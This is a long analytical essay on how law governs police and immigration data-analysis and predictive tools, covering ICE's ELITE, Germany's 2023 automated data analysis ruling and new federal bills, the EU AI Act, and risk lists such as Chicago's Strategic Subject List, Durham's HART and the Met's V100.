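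The second description is in the public inventory of AI uses kept by ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, ELITE uses a large language model to extract addresses buried in criminal records and warrants, and officers review the resulting leads. DHS accepted that this kind of use is presumed high-impact but determined that ELITE is not high-impact.

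DHS gave three reasons: the tool's outputs are limited to "normalized address data", officers review and validate them before acting, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) similarly said that ELITE finds likely addresses for specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is not meant for the mass prioritisation of places. On that account, the tool helps officers reach known targets and does not find new ones.

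EFF replied that sworn testimony from Oregon contradicts this, because agents described using ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps. It also cited the guide's instruction to turn off filters so that the map displays every target in a special-operations dataset. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes an ICE official who testified that officers would go to a denser area rather than to a house with one pin and a 10 per cent likelihood that the person lived there. Feng and Stanley report testimony that the map counted people with an "immigration nexus", which could include naturalised citizens. They think the inventory considerably understates the tool's power and doubt that promises of human oversight last in practice.

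The Oregon case was about warrantless arrests, and the court did not rule on how DHS classified its software, but the judge made findings about how officers carried out the arrests. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, he wrote in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed agricultural workers lived.

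The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different things. M-25-21 applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, and DHS says that ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses. If ordinary software with fixed rules draws the map and calculates the confidence score, the entry could be accurate and still omit most of what makes ELITE a targeting tool. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on ELITE's accuracy or its safeguards for human review.

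DHS's reasons vary in strength. The second is not enough on its own, because a use can meet the definition even with human oversight. The first and third are more persuasive about whether ICE may deport a man, because the grounds for removing him come from his immigration history, not his address. They are less persuasive about which door officers knock on, because the software's output may be a principal basis for that visit, and if the address is wrong, officers confront whoever lives there. They are weakest when officers use the map to choose a neighbourhood, because there may have been no individual investigation by then, and the density of pins may be the main reason for going.

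The public evidence therefore gives some support to DHS's classification when AI extracts an address and an officer then verifies it. It gives little support for sweeps, if AI helps to produce what officers see on the map. Palantir says that its platforms log every interaction, so ICE could probably measure how often officers reject a lead and what they open before accepting one. Those figures would be better evidence than a statement that officers validate the outputs. Written arrest reports may not be reliable enough. In November 2026 the same Oregon judge found that an ICE officer had lied in one and that the agency had violated his order. OPB's *'This is sloppy work'* (2026) reports that the judge questioned the truthfulness of all ICE arrest reports from the state.

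Other DHS tools besides ELITE also avoided the high-impact label. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counted 205 active AI uses at DHS, of which 51 were high-impact and another 46 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of those 46, DHS reasoned, as it did for ELITE, that the software only supported a decision. The label also doesn't guarantee protection. ICE classed its face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact but was using it in the field before it had finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

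A European agency with the same tool would first have to establish what the tool was for. If police used it to find people wanted for crimes, article 11 would apply in the EU and sections 50A to 50D in Britain. Civil immigration enforcement generally comes under the GDPR or its British version instead. In the EU, SCHUFA would then be directly relevant, and a court could examine whether officers drew strongly on the scores when deciding whom to detain.

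The claim that ELITE merely supplies addresses would also carry less weight in Europe. Both the EU and British definitions of profiling include predicting a person's location or movements, which is close to what an address confidence score does. A British reviewer would have to consider how far that score determined the outcome. An officer who checked the person's file, confirmed the address from another source and sometimes rejected a lead would probably be meaningfully involved in the decision, but one who drove to each address on the map and detained whoever matched the photograph might not be.

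The British and EU rules have their own weakness when software selects a place, since they protect people about whom an agency takes a decision using personal data. A man arrested in a sweep may never have appeared on the map, and he would find it hard to show that the software took a decision about him, even though officers came to his street because of his neighbours' data. The American test fits his situation better because it covers actions that significantly affect any individual's civil liberties. But he could not enforce it, because M-25-21 governs only how agencies use AI and creates no rights for the public.

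## Authorising the data and the analysis

Rules about decisions apply late in the process. By the time anyone asks whether an officer really decided to stop a driver, software may have searched the records of thousands of other people who will never know. German constitutional law regulates the search itself. The state must justify it even if no decision follows, and a more powerful search needs stronger grounds.

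The leading authority is *Automated data analysis*, a judgment that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) issued on 16 February 2023. Two groups of complainants had challenged police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg.

### The system in Hesse

Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The platform drew automatically on three police databases: law enforcement records, a system for managing all cases, and data kept for future investigations. It also took in telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and messages that officers had sent each other. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. They were trying to avert a danger in 2,000 of these, and taking precautions against serious crimes that somebody might commit later in the other 12,000. Hamburg had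 largely copied Hesse's law but had never used it.

The Hesse government argued that without such software, officers would miss signs of imminent crimes because the records were held in separate systems. It cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had shown how poorly the authorities shared information with each other.

The court accepted that the analysis served a legitimate aim and that no less intrusive method would work as well, so the dispute was about the conditions for using it. It reviewed only the precautionary power, because the complainants had not shown clearly enough how the rest of the laws might violate their rights. The power to avert dangers stayed in force, and the court did not decide whether either state had adequate procedural safeguards for AI.

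### Why linking records is a separate interference

The German constitution protects "informational self-determination", a person's right to control how others use data about them. The state interferes with this right when it collects the data. According to the court, the state interferes again when it analyses the data automatically, and this second interference affects everyone whose data it uses, including people the software does not flag.

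One reason is that the police are using the data for a new purpose. If a woman gives officers her details because she saw a burglary, that justifies recording them, but not using them in a later search for members of a drug gang. The same authority may generally reuse data as a lead for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the court asks whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the data again, for that purpose, by equally intrusive means. Stricter limits apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

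The other reason is that analysis can produce information nobody had before. A car, an address and a phone contact may reveal little separately, but together they can show where someone goes and whom they meet. The court observed that the limits on reusing data date from a time when people did most of the linking, and the labour involved restricted what the police could learn. Agencies buy analysis software to remove that restriction, so the older limits may no longer protect people enough. The software may also connect innocent people to a suspect and lead the police to investigate them.

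*Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* (Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff, 2026) similarly argues that police software can remove bureaucratic friction that serves as a check on the state. But friction protects people haphazardly and, as the NSU case showed, can shield murderers as well as bystanders. The court's approach is better than keeping the police slow, because under it the legislature chooses the limits.

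### How data and method determine the grounds required

A legislature can make an analysis less intrusive by restricting the data. It can exclude social media, biometric data or anything from the intelligence services, or admit only records about suspects and their close contacts. It can also set deletion dates, limit access to a few trained staff and require officers to add files by hand for each search. The court also counts it in the state's favour when a search clears most people within seconds and the police take no further action against them.

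The method of analysis matters as much as the data. Looking up a known name in several databases at once is relatively mild. A search becomes more serious with each further automatic step, and when it doesn't use a term that comes from the facts of a case. The most serious methods include searching for mere statistical anomalies and scoring how dangerous a person is. The court worried, partly because of the EU ruling on airline passenger data, that self-learning systems can build their own profiles that officers cannot retrace. It held that the police may use these systems only with special procedural safeguards.

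Identifying targets usually requires stronger grounds than looking up a known suspect. But rules about decisions treat the two alike, as long as a person decides what to do with the result.

| What the law allows | Grounds required |
|---|---|
| Serious interference, for example through almost unlimited data, open searches or machine assessments of individuals | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
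| Less serious interference, because the law restricts data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower degree of danger to a particularly weighty one |
| No more insight than slow manual work could give, or a search that identifies only places | Keeping to the limits on reusing the data may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" does not require certainty that an attack is coming, but general experience is not enough to establish one. There must be facts that point to a type of incident within a foreseeable time, and to people the police can identify well enough to direct the measure mainly at them. A credible report that two named men have bought explosives and photographed a station would probably qualify, but knowing that attacks become more likely before elections would not.

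The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed because they allowed almost any data and any method on much weaker grounds. The court judged the laws by what they allowed, even though the software of the time could not do all of it. Hesse explained that in practice its police always started from a crime that someone had committed or was suspected of, and then asked whether similar crimes were likely. The court did not think this practice was enough, since it did not tie the search to an identifiable danger.

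The court declared Hamburg's provision void. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 under interim conditions, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The police had to suspect a particularly serious offence and expect similar ones that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone tapping, informants and comparable measures. Written reasons matter because the people affected rarely learn of a search and so cannot take it to court, and a data protection officer who checks a sample of cases has little else to judge them by.

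Like the British and EU rules on decisions, the third row of the table does little for someone whom officers stop because of where he is standing. PredPol's forecasts, unlike ICE's map, would probably qualify for the easier treatment because they identify places and not individuals.

### New laws since 2023

Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that, on the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, interpreted it as allowing automated analysis in principle and announced a state law for Bavaria's own system, VeRA. Three months later, Germany's data protection authorities set out the court's requirements in the DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), which they addressed to intelligence services as well as the police.

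Both readings have some basis, and legislators have mostly acted on Herrmann's. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation since the ruling, and notes that two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. He adds that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies, the court had likewise asked for changes instead of rejecting the instrument altogether. A government that loses a case can therefore expect to keep the software after redrafting the law.

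Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the court's suggestions for limiting the data. One possible reason is that the suggestions mainly help a legislature that wants its police to search before there is an identifiable danger. A legislature that accepts the higher threshold gains less from limiting the data.

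The federal government largely chose the higher threshold. Its main bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), went to parliament in May 2026 and covers the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police. Under draft section 9b, the BKA could combine and analyse the data available to it on either of two grounds. The first is a suspicion, based on specific facts, that someone has committed an offence that is on the statutory list for phone tapping and is also serious in the particular case. The second is that specific facts justify the assumption that someone will commit such an offence against life, liberty, the security of the state or comparably important interests, within a foreseeable time and in a way that is known at least in kind.

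The BKA could direct the analysis at suspects, people responsible for a danger and, if their interests do not outweigh the need, certain others, such as possible witnesses. It could not connect the platform directly to the internet or to registers outside police data law, but it could add records from targeted queries of those registers. The software could find links between people, classify them, weight search criteria and produce statistics. A senior official or a legally qualified member of staff would have to order each analysis, and the BKA would log who the target was. The same section bans solely automated decisions with adverse effects, as one of several safeguards.

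The government expects to spend about €41 million setting up the analysis platform in 2027 and 2028. It expects licences and running costs to be €20.7 million in 2027, rising to €27 million a year by 2030. A second bill covers the BKA's work against international terrorism. A third, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would add a general power to analyse data across criminal cases as section 98e of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Parliament first debated the package on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). On 20 October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned.

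### The dispute over the federal bills

The detectives' union, the BDK (2026), makes much the same argument as Hesse did. It says that the central problem of modern policing is the inability to evaluate information, rather than a lack of it, because the data lies unstructured in separate systems. *Wenn Kriminalität digital wird, muss der Staat nachziehen* (BDK, 2026) adds that organised crime and terrorist networks increasingly escape traditional methods. The argument is plausible, and the court accepted a version of it. Hesse's figure of 14,000 cases a year shows that officers find the software useful, but it does not measure how many crimes the software prevented or how many people it wrongly connected to a crime.

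The civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) called the interior ministry's earlier drafts largely unconstitutional. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reports that expert opinion at a hearing in September ranged from approval to complete rejection.

The bill's threshold for preventing crime is hard to fault because it closely follows the court's definition of an identifiable danger, but the threshold for investigating past crime is easier to challenge. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) considers the thresholds in the criminal procedure bill too low. The BKA bill relies on the phone-tapping list, whereas the court's interim order for Hesse used a shorter list of particularly serious offences. The government can reply that the order was temporary, concerned prevention and, according to the court, did not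 predetermine any new law.

Brüning also objects that the criminal procedure bill does not require a judge's order. Section 9b of the BKA bill doesn't either, although the same bill does require one before the BKA asks a body outside the EU to match faces or other biometric data against the internet. A judge would be independent of the investigation, but might not catch much, because the judge would see the request and not the thousands of records the search would cover.

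The court said that a law permitting analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly rule out self-learning systems and restrict the methods. It did not say whether a law that sets the higher threshold needs the same restrictions, which may be the most important legal question. Section 9b sets few limits on method, and the government says the police need AI. The bill is fairly secure legally if the threshold alone is enough, but its safeguards look weak if it is not. For example, the BKA would have to ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use, but section 9b does not say how anyone would test for them. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, complains that the bills leave open how they will prevent discrimination, secure human control and give people an effective remedy.

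To make searches fast, police forces can merge their databases into a permanent pool that includes data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta, 2026) argues that the pool is itself a serious interference, even before any analysis begins, and that the existing and planned laws are unconstitutional because they specify neither whose data the pool may hold nor for how long. Section 9b could be read as requiring the same grounds for combining data as for analysing it, which would meet part of this objection. But the section sets no storage period, and a platform that had to gather its data afresh for every case would lose much of the speed that the government wants during an attack.

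In *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie*, Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026) fear a broader change in which the police exercise control further and further ahead of any concrete danger. Singelnstein represented the complainants against Hesse. The concern applies most clearly to laws that allow precautionary searches. It is a weaker objection to section 9b, which requires facts about a crime or a person, unless officers come to treat this as a formality.

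### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tool itself by imposing duties on the companies that supply it and the agencies that use it. Like the American memo but unlike the German ruling, the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

Since February 2025, article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car as examples of the characteristics covered. A tool that rated a man with no criminal record as a likely burglar only because of his age, street and debts would be illegal. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly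 linked to the crime.

"Solely" here refers to the basis of the prediction, whereas in the rules on automated decisions it refers to the absence of a human. An officer who reads the burglar score carefully before acting on it does not make the tool lawful, because the officer has no facts about a burglary either. Repeat offenders are a harder case because their earlier convictions are verifiable facts, but about other crimes, and it is unclear at what point such facts are enough for a forecast to rest on more than profiling.

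Many police tools that fall outside the ban are "high-risk", which means they are allowed but subject to duties. This category includes AI that assesses the risk of offending using more than profiling alone, evaluates the reliability of evidence, or profiles people during an investigation. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police data analysis tools will usually fall into it. A supplier can argue that its tool is exempt because it does only narrow or preparatory work, but a tool that profiles people is never exempt. DHS's argument that software merely supports a decision would therefore not exempt such a tool.

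Suppliers of high-risk tools must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Police forces must assign trained staff to that oversight, monitor the tool, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. They must also register it in a non-public part of the EU database.

The Act as adopted made these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for police tools, so an agency should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A force buying software now should require compliance in the contract, since it will probably still be using the product when the duties apply.

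These rules do not cover AI that a public or private organisation uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so the same software can be exempt in an intelligence service and high-risk in a police force. Counter-terrorism is difficult to classify because both police and intelligence services do it. A police force that shares a platform with an intelligence service could not rely on the exclusion for its own criminal investigations, since the platform would no longer serve national security exclusively.

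### Judging one request

Such laws set limits, but someone still has to decide whether a particular search is justified. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a Turing Institute study, proposes a framework for making that judgement in British agencies. The framework covers the analysis of data an agency already holds and supplements the existing authorisation process. It groups its questions under six factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. The study drew on the literature and on interviews and focus groups with only 14 participants, most of whom had worked in relevant roles, so the framework reflects practitioners' concerns better than those of the people they search for.

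Suppose arsonists have attacked three electricity substations in five weeks. A detective asks to combine number-plate readings, arrest records, the log of calls to the police and data from phones seized in other cases, so that a tool can rank everyone it could link to the fires.

The cameras recorded 15,000 vehicles near the substations in the hours before the fires. These readings are plainly relevant, even though almost all of the drivers had nothing to do with the fires. The call log is less clearly relevant, and using it would bring in data about victims and witnesses. The phones contain private messages from people whom nobody suspects of arson.

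Sixty vehicles passed at least two of the substations, and six of those passed all three. An analyst can check that list against the camera records. A ranking of people by their supposed involvement would be much harder to check and would reveal more about them.

The reviewer should find out whether the tool can stop after matching number plates or automatically follows each owner's contacts. The reviewer also needs to know how often it misreads a plate.

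**Human inspection.** An analyst may notice that one of the six vehicles is a delivery van on its normal route. But reading the driver's file is also an intrusion, so inspecting six files is easier to justify than inspecting sixty.

**Data management.** The force should delete the results for vehicles seen only once. It should also avoid recording the sixty owners as "linked to arson" in a general database, where another tool might pick up the label. Janjeva and colleagues warn about such cumulative intrusion, in which connected systems feed into one another over a long period.

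Another fire may be only days away. That urgency favours starting with the narrow search, because matching the plates takes minutes and checking six owners takes perhaps a day.

On these facts, the reviewer should approve the plate matching and a check of the six owners against arrest records, and refuse the call log, the phones and the ranking. If checking the six produces no leads, the detective can apply again with a reason to look at the other fifty-four. Another reviewer might reasonably include all sixty from the start, given the danger to the power supply.

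The German test would also require facts pointing to particular people before the police could search to prevent a fourth fire, but they have only a pattern of fires. They would probably have to justify the search as an investigation of the three crimes already committed. Even then, section 9b would let the BKA direct an analysis only at listed groups such as suspects, and the police do not yet have a reason to suspect any of the drivers.

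## Ranking people the agency already knows

The police in the arson example had no suspects. More often, a force knows of thousands of people whom officers have arrested or victims have accused, and has too few staff to deal with them all. Ranking these people is easier than searching a whole population for strangers, because a larger share of them will offend and the force knows more about each. But if the offence being predicted is rare, most of the people at the top of the list will still not commit it.

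### Building and judging a list

Designers first choose an outcome to predict. Databases don't record "dangerousness", so designers pick an event that is recorded and could happen within a fixed period, such as an arrest for violence in the next two years. They then take old cases in which the outcome is known, work out which facts in the records were associated with it, and use those facts to score people now. For some lists, designers use no statistics and instead add up points for past offences according to their seriousness.

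The cut-off usually depends on how many people staff have time to deal with, so it reflects the agency's budget more than the danger anyone poses. The last person on the list and the first person left off may have almost the same score, and the cut-off moves if fewer officers are available.

A hypothetical police force has records on 50,000 people, of whom 250 will commit serious violence within a year. Its staff can visit only 200 people, so they visit those with the highest risk scores.

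| | Visited | Not visited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will commit serious violence | 30 | 220 | 250 |
| Will not | 170 | 49,580 | 49,750 |
| Total | 200 | 49,800 | 50,000 |

Precision is 15 per cent and recall is 12 per cent. Picking 200 names at random would find one future offender on average, so the list is thirty times better than chance. Yet 170 of the visits go to people who would not have offended, and 220 future offenders get no visit. A vendor and a critic can therefore both describe the list accurately while citing different figures.

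If more staff allowed the force to visit 400 people, and the second 200 included 15 future offenders, recall would rise to 18 per cent but precision would fall to about 11 per cent. Precision would fall because the first 200 already included the strongest cases.

### Whether a visit helps or harms

These figures don't show whether the visits are a good idea. Suppose staff offer a job, drug treatment or help moving away from a feud, and this prevents one in five of the attacks that the people they visit would have committed. The 200 visits would then prevent six attacks. The 170 people who would not have attacked anyone would get an offer they could decline, so few of them would have much to complain about.

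Officers might instead knock on the person's door and warn him that they are watching him. The neighbours might notice, and a man who had been staying out of trouble may conclude that the police have made up their minds about him. If the warnings prevent six attacks but provoke six of the 170 (about 3.5 per cent) into violence, the visits do not reduce violence overall, even though the scores are identical in both cases. A 15 per cent chance of future violence is also a poor basis for coercion, since an arrest generally requires grounds to suspect a particular offence.

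Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, similarly argue that false positives matter less when the treatment is benign and cheap, but can become a huge problem when it is invasive. They also report the criminologist Richard Berk's argument that wrongly identifying someone as a future offender probably does less harm than missing a real one. That is plausible for an offer of help but much less so for months of surveillance, especially when there are several false positives for each correct name.

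The people at greatest risk may not be the ones a visit will help most. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Chicago with 2,456 men, some chosen by an algorithm and others referred by outreach workers. The programme offered an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy. Both methods found men at very high risk, but the programme did not significantly reduce the trial's main measure of serious violence. Among the men referred by outreach workers, however, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and most of the improvement was among those the algorithm also rated as higher-risk. This result is for one subgroup, though the researchers had planned to examine it. It suggests that an agency may do best by using a score to find risk and people with local knowledge to judge who will accept help.

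### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police's "heat list" was officially called the Strategic Subject List. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version, which the police started using in March 2013 to reduce gun violence. It predicted who would become a homicide victim, not who would kill. For each person with an arrest record, the model counted how many of the people arrested with him had later become homicide victims. It then did the same for people arrested with those associates, and it gave more weight to recent links.

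Headquarters adjusted the results using its own intelligence and sent district commanders 426 names. These adjustments left many people with similar scores off the list, so Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had a group for comparison. They began with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to closely resemble the people on the list in age, criminal record and other characteristics, and corrected statistically for the remaining differences in risk.

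Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Three of the 426 were among the city's 405 homicide victims. Their homicide rate was more than 200 times that of residents without a criminal record, but over 99 per cent of the victims were not on the list. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but the decline had begun months earlier.

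The list did change what the police did. People on it were about 50 per cent more likely to have a "contact card", which officers fill in after an encounter. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The second result is fragile, because it rests on nine arrests, compared with five in the matched group, and was the only significant difference among five outcomes. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers searched the list for possible suspects. If so, they were using a prediction of who might be killed to find suspects, although Saunders and colleagues point out that this may have helped to solve some shootings.

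The pilot was a poor test of prevention, because commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. More than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at police performance meetings did not mention the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal scheme, in which the commander and a representative of a local charity visited people to warn them of the risk.

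Later versions may have predicted better. According to Saunders and colleagues, the developers reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, though that outcome was broader than homicide and covered a longer period. In May 2016, Chicago magazine reported a police statement that three out of four shooting victims that year were on the list, but noted that nobody could verify it independently. The share of victims on the list means little unless one knows how long the list was. The magazine put it at over a thousand names, but the police eventually scored hundreds of thousands of people.

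The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had risk scores by July 2018, because the model covered everyone arrested in the four years before each calculation. An arrest for speeding could therefore give someone a score, but the model left out shooting victims who had never been arrested. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The model also counted arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges. People whom the police warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if they were arrested again.

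Officers often misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, whereas police records identified 16.3 per cent as confirmed members. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. In August 2019, the police had still not received a copy of the algorithm from the researchers who built it. The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out.

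### Durham's HART

HART, the Durham custody tool, classed suspects as high risk if it forecast that they would commit a serious offence, such as robbery or grievous bodily harm, within two years. It classed them as moderate risk if it forecast only a lesser offence, and as low risk if it forecast none. The model was a "random forest" of 509 decision trees. Each tree voted for a class, and the class with the most votes became the forecast.

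Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested the model on Durham's 14,882 custody events from 2013, which its designers had not used to build it. The table gives the results as percentages of all 14,882 events.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence recorded | Only lesser offences recorded | No offence recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
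| High | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 18.49 |
| Moderate | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 | 50.95 |
| Low | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 | 30.55 |

As Durham wanted, the designers had weighted the model most heavily against calling someone low-risk who then committed a serious offence. The model made this error 108 times. It made the opposite error, calling someone high-risk who then had no recorded offence, 332 times, or about three times as often. The weighting had the intended effect, as only 2.4 per cent of people with a low forecast later had a serious offence recorded.

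This caution led to many wrong high-risk forecasts. Only 33.8 per cent were correct, compared with 48.5 per cent when the designers built the model. In about 1,800 cases, HART classed someone as high-risk who had no serious offence recorded in the next two years. Urwin's test applied the model to old cases, so these forecasts affected nobody in 2013. Once Durham put HART into use, though, a high-risk forecast made a suspect ineligible for Checkpoint, the rehabilitation programme. If Checkpoint reduced reoffending, the weighting may have denied some people help that could have made the public safer.

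The force's definition of the worst error also left out an error that mattered for Checkpoint. About 730 times in the test, a person whose moderate forecast would have met the programme's risk condition went on to have a serious offence recorded. This error was nearly seven times as common as the one the designers had tried hardest to avoid. It made up 4.88 per cent of all cases, up from 2.25 per cent when they built the model.

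Even some of the "serious offences" are doubtful. Urwin examined three of the 108 worst errors in detail, and none of the three men was convicted of the offence that HART had supposedly failed to predict. The police arrested two of them but took no further action, and the third was acquitted. Three cases are too few to show how common this was. HART also used only Durham's own records, and in two of the six wrong forecasts that Urwin studied, the national police computer held more of the suspect's criminal history.

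Durham asked custody officers to make their own forecasts without seeing HART's. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that the officers and the model agreed only 55.5 per cent of the time. Officers tended to avoid the extremes and chose moderate risk in 61.4 per cent of cases. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that when researchers followed up suspects from 2016 and 2017, HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and officers 52.2 per cent. HART's low-risk forecasts were correct 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the officers'.

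Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* compares HART's 53.8 per cent accuracy with flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair because HART sorted people into three classes, not two. HART was useful but not impressive when measured against a better benchmark, calling everyone moderate-risk, which would have been right 48 per cent of the time in the 2013 data.

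Fair Trials, a campaign group, found that Durham had used HART on 12,200 people more than 22,000 times, with about 3,300 high-risk results. Thompson says Durham stopped using it in September 2020, while Fair Trials says 2021. The force said it stopped because constantly updating the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. An agency that buys a forecasting tool to save staff time should budget for staff to maintain it.

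### Lists in use in 2025 and 2026

One of Britain's best-documented current lists uses no AI. Every month, London's Metropolitan Police rank about 35,000 people suspected of violence against women and girls. According to the force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023), which the force has since updated, the ranking tool uses every relevant offence report from the past year that names the person as a suspect. Each offence has a value based on the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point, and a suspect's score is the sum of these values.

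The project, usually called V100, can include someone on the basis of allegations alone, but there must be at least two, about offences on different dates. A man named in a single rape report is therefore not ranked. Two teams check the top 100 for mistakes and duplicates, and local officers write a profile of each person new to the list. At a later meeting, staff can point out that an investigation has already cleared someone. Officers then choose tactics and assign an average of about fifteen cases per meeting.

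The force describes the top 100 as "thousands of times more dangerous" than most of the other suspects. The score cannot show this, because it measures the seriousness of past allegations, and the assessment does not test how well those allegations predict future violence. The score is easier to defend as a way to decide which allegations detectives should read first. In an early analysis, 92 per cent of the top 100 faced an allegation of murder or rape, which deserves investigation whether or not it predicts future violence.

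The Independent reported that Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, welcomed the conviction of 100 offenders under V100. That figure does not show how much the list helped, because detectives might well have caught some of these men without it. A better test would be for the force to compare what happens to suspects ranked just above and just below the cut-off of 100, since the two groups are probably much alike.

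V100 would also fall outside the EU's AI Act and the American memo, since both exclude software that only follows rules written by people. A reviewer who asks only about AI will miss it, even though it influences whom detectives pursue as directly as HART influenced who got a place on Checkpoint.

Other agencies want tools that make actual predictions. The Spectator Australia (2026) cites a report in the Telegraph that the British government plans to use predictive analytics to find the 1,000 men who pose the greatest risk to women and girls in England and Wales. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, used freedom of information requests to uncover a project in which the Ministry of Justice worked with police to predict who will commit murder. According to The Decoder, a ministry spokesperson said the project was only for research and would use data only on people with convictions. Murder is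 so rare that even a very good model would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

Michigan planned to begin testing a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026. A prisoner's classification helps to determine how freely they can move and which courses they can take. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate, but that their announcement did not explain how they calculated this figure. In the invented force above, a 30 per cent improvement could mean that 39 of the 200 visits went to future offenders instead of 30, while the other 161 still went to people who would not go on to offend.

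It is fair to compare these tools with how well officers predict without them. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) studied officers in England and Wales who must predict serious reoffending with little help beyond a flawed questionnaire. The officers' predictions were poor, and in some cases worse than chance. More skilled officers used information the questionnaire did not capture to improve their predictions, while less skilled officers used such information in ways that made theirs less accurate. These findings are a good reason to give officers better tools, but they do not show that any particular tool is better.

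### When police records confirm the ranking

All these lists depend on records that the police helped to create. An arrest shows that an officer suspected somebody, and people who offend without attracting police attention do not appear in the records. Suppose two groups of 100 men each include ten who will deal drugs this year. Police watch the first group closely and catch six of the ten, but catch only two in the second. Going by the records, men in the first group will then seem three times as likely to deal drugs. If the force responds by watching them even more closely, next year's figures will appear to confirm the ranking.

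HART's developers warned of this danger in a 2017 study that Fair Trials quotes. They said that targeting high-risk postcodes would produce more arrests there, which would then enter later versions of the model. Durham later altered the tool amid concern that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. Another predictor, the number of intelligence reports about a suspect, was even more exposed to this danger, because officers could raise a man's count by giving him more attention. HART counted the reports without considering whether they were true. People with high-risk forecasts had 71 reports on average, and people with low-risk forecasts had fewer than two.

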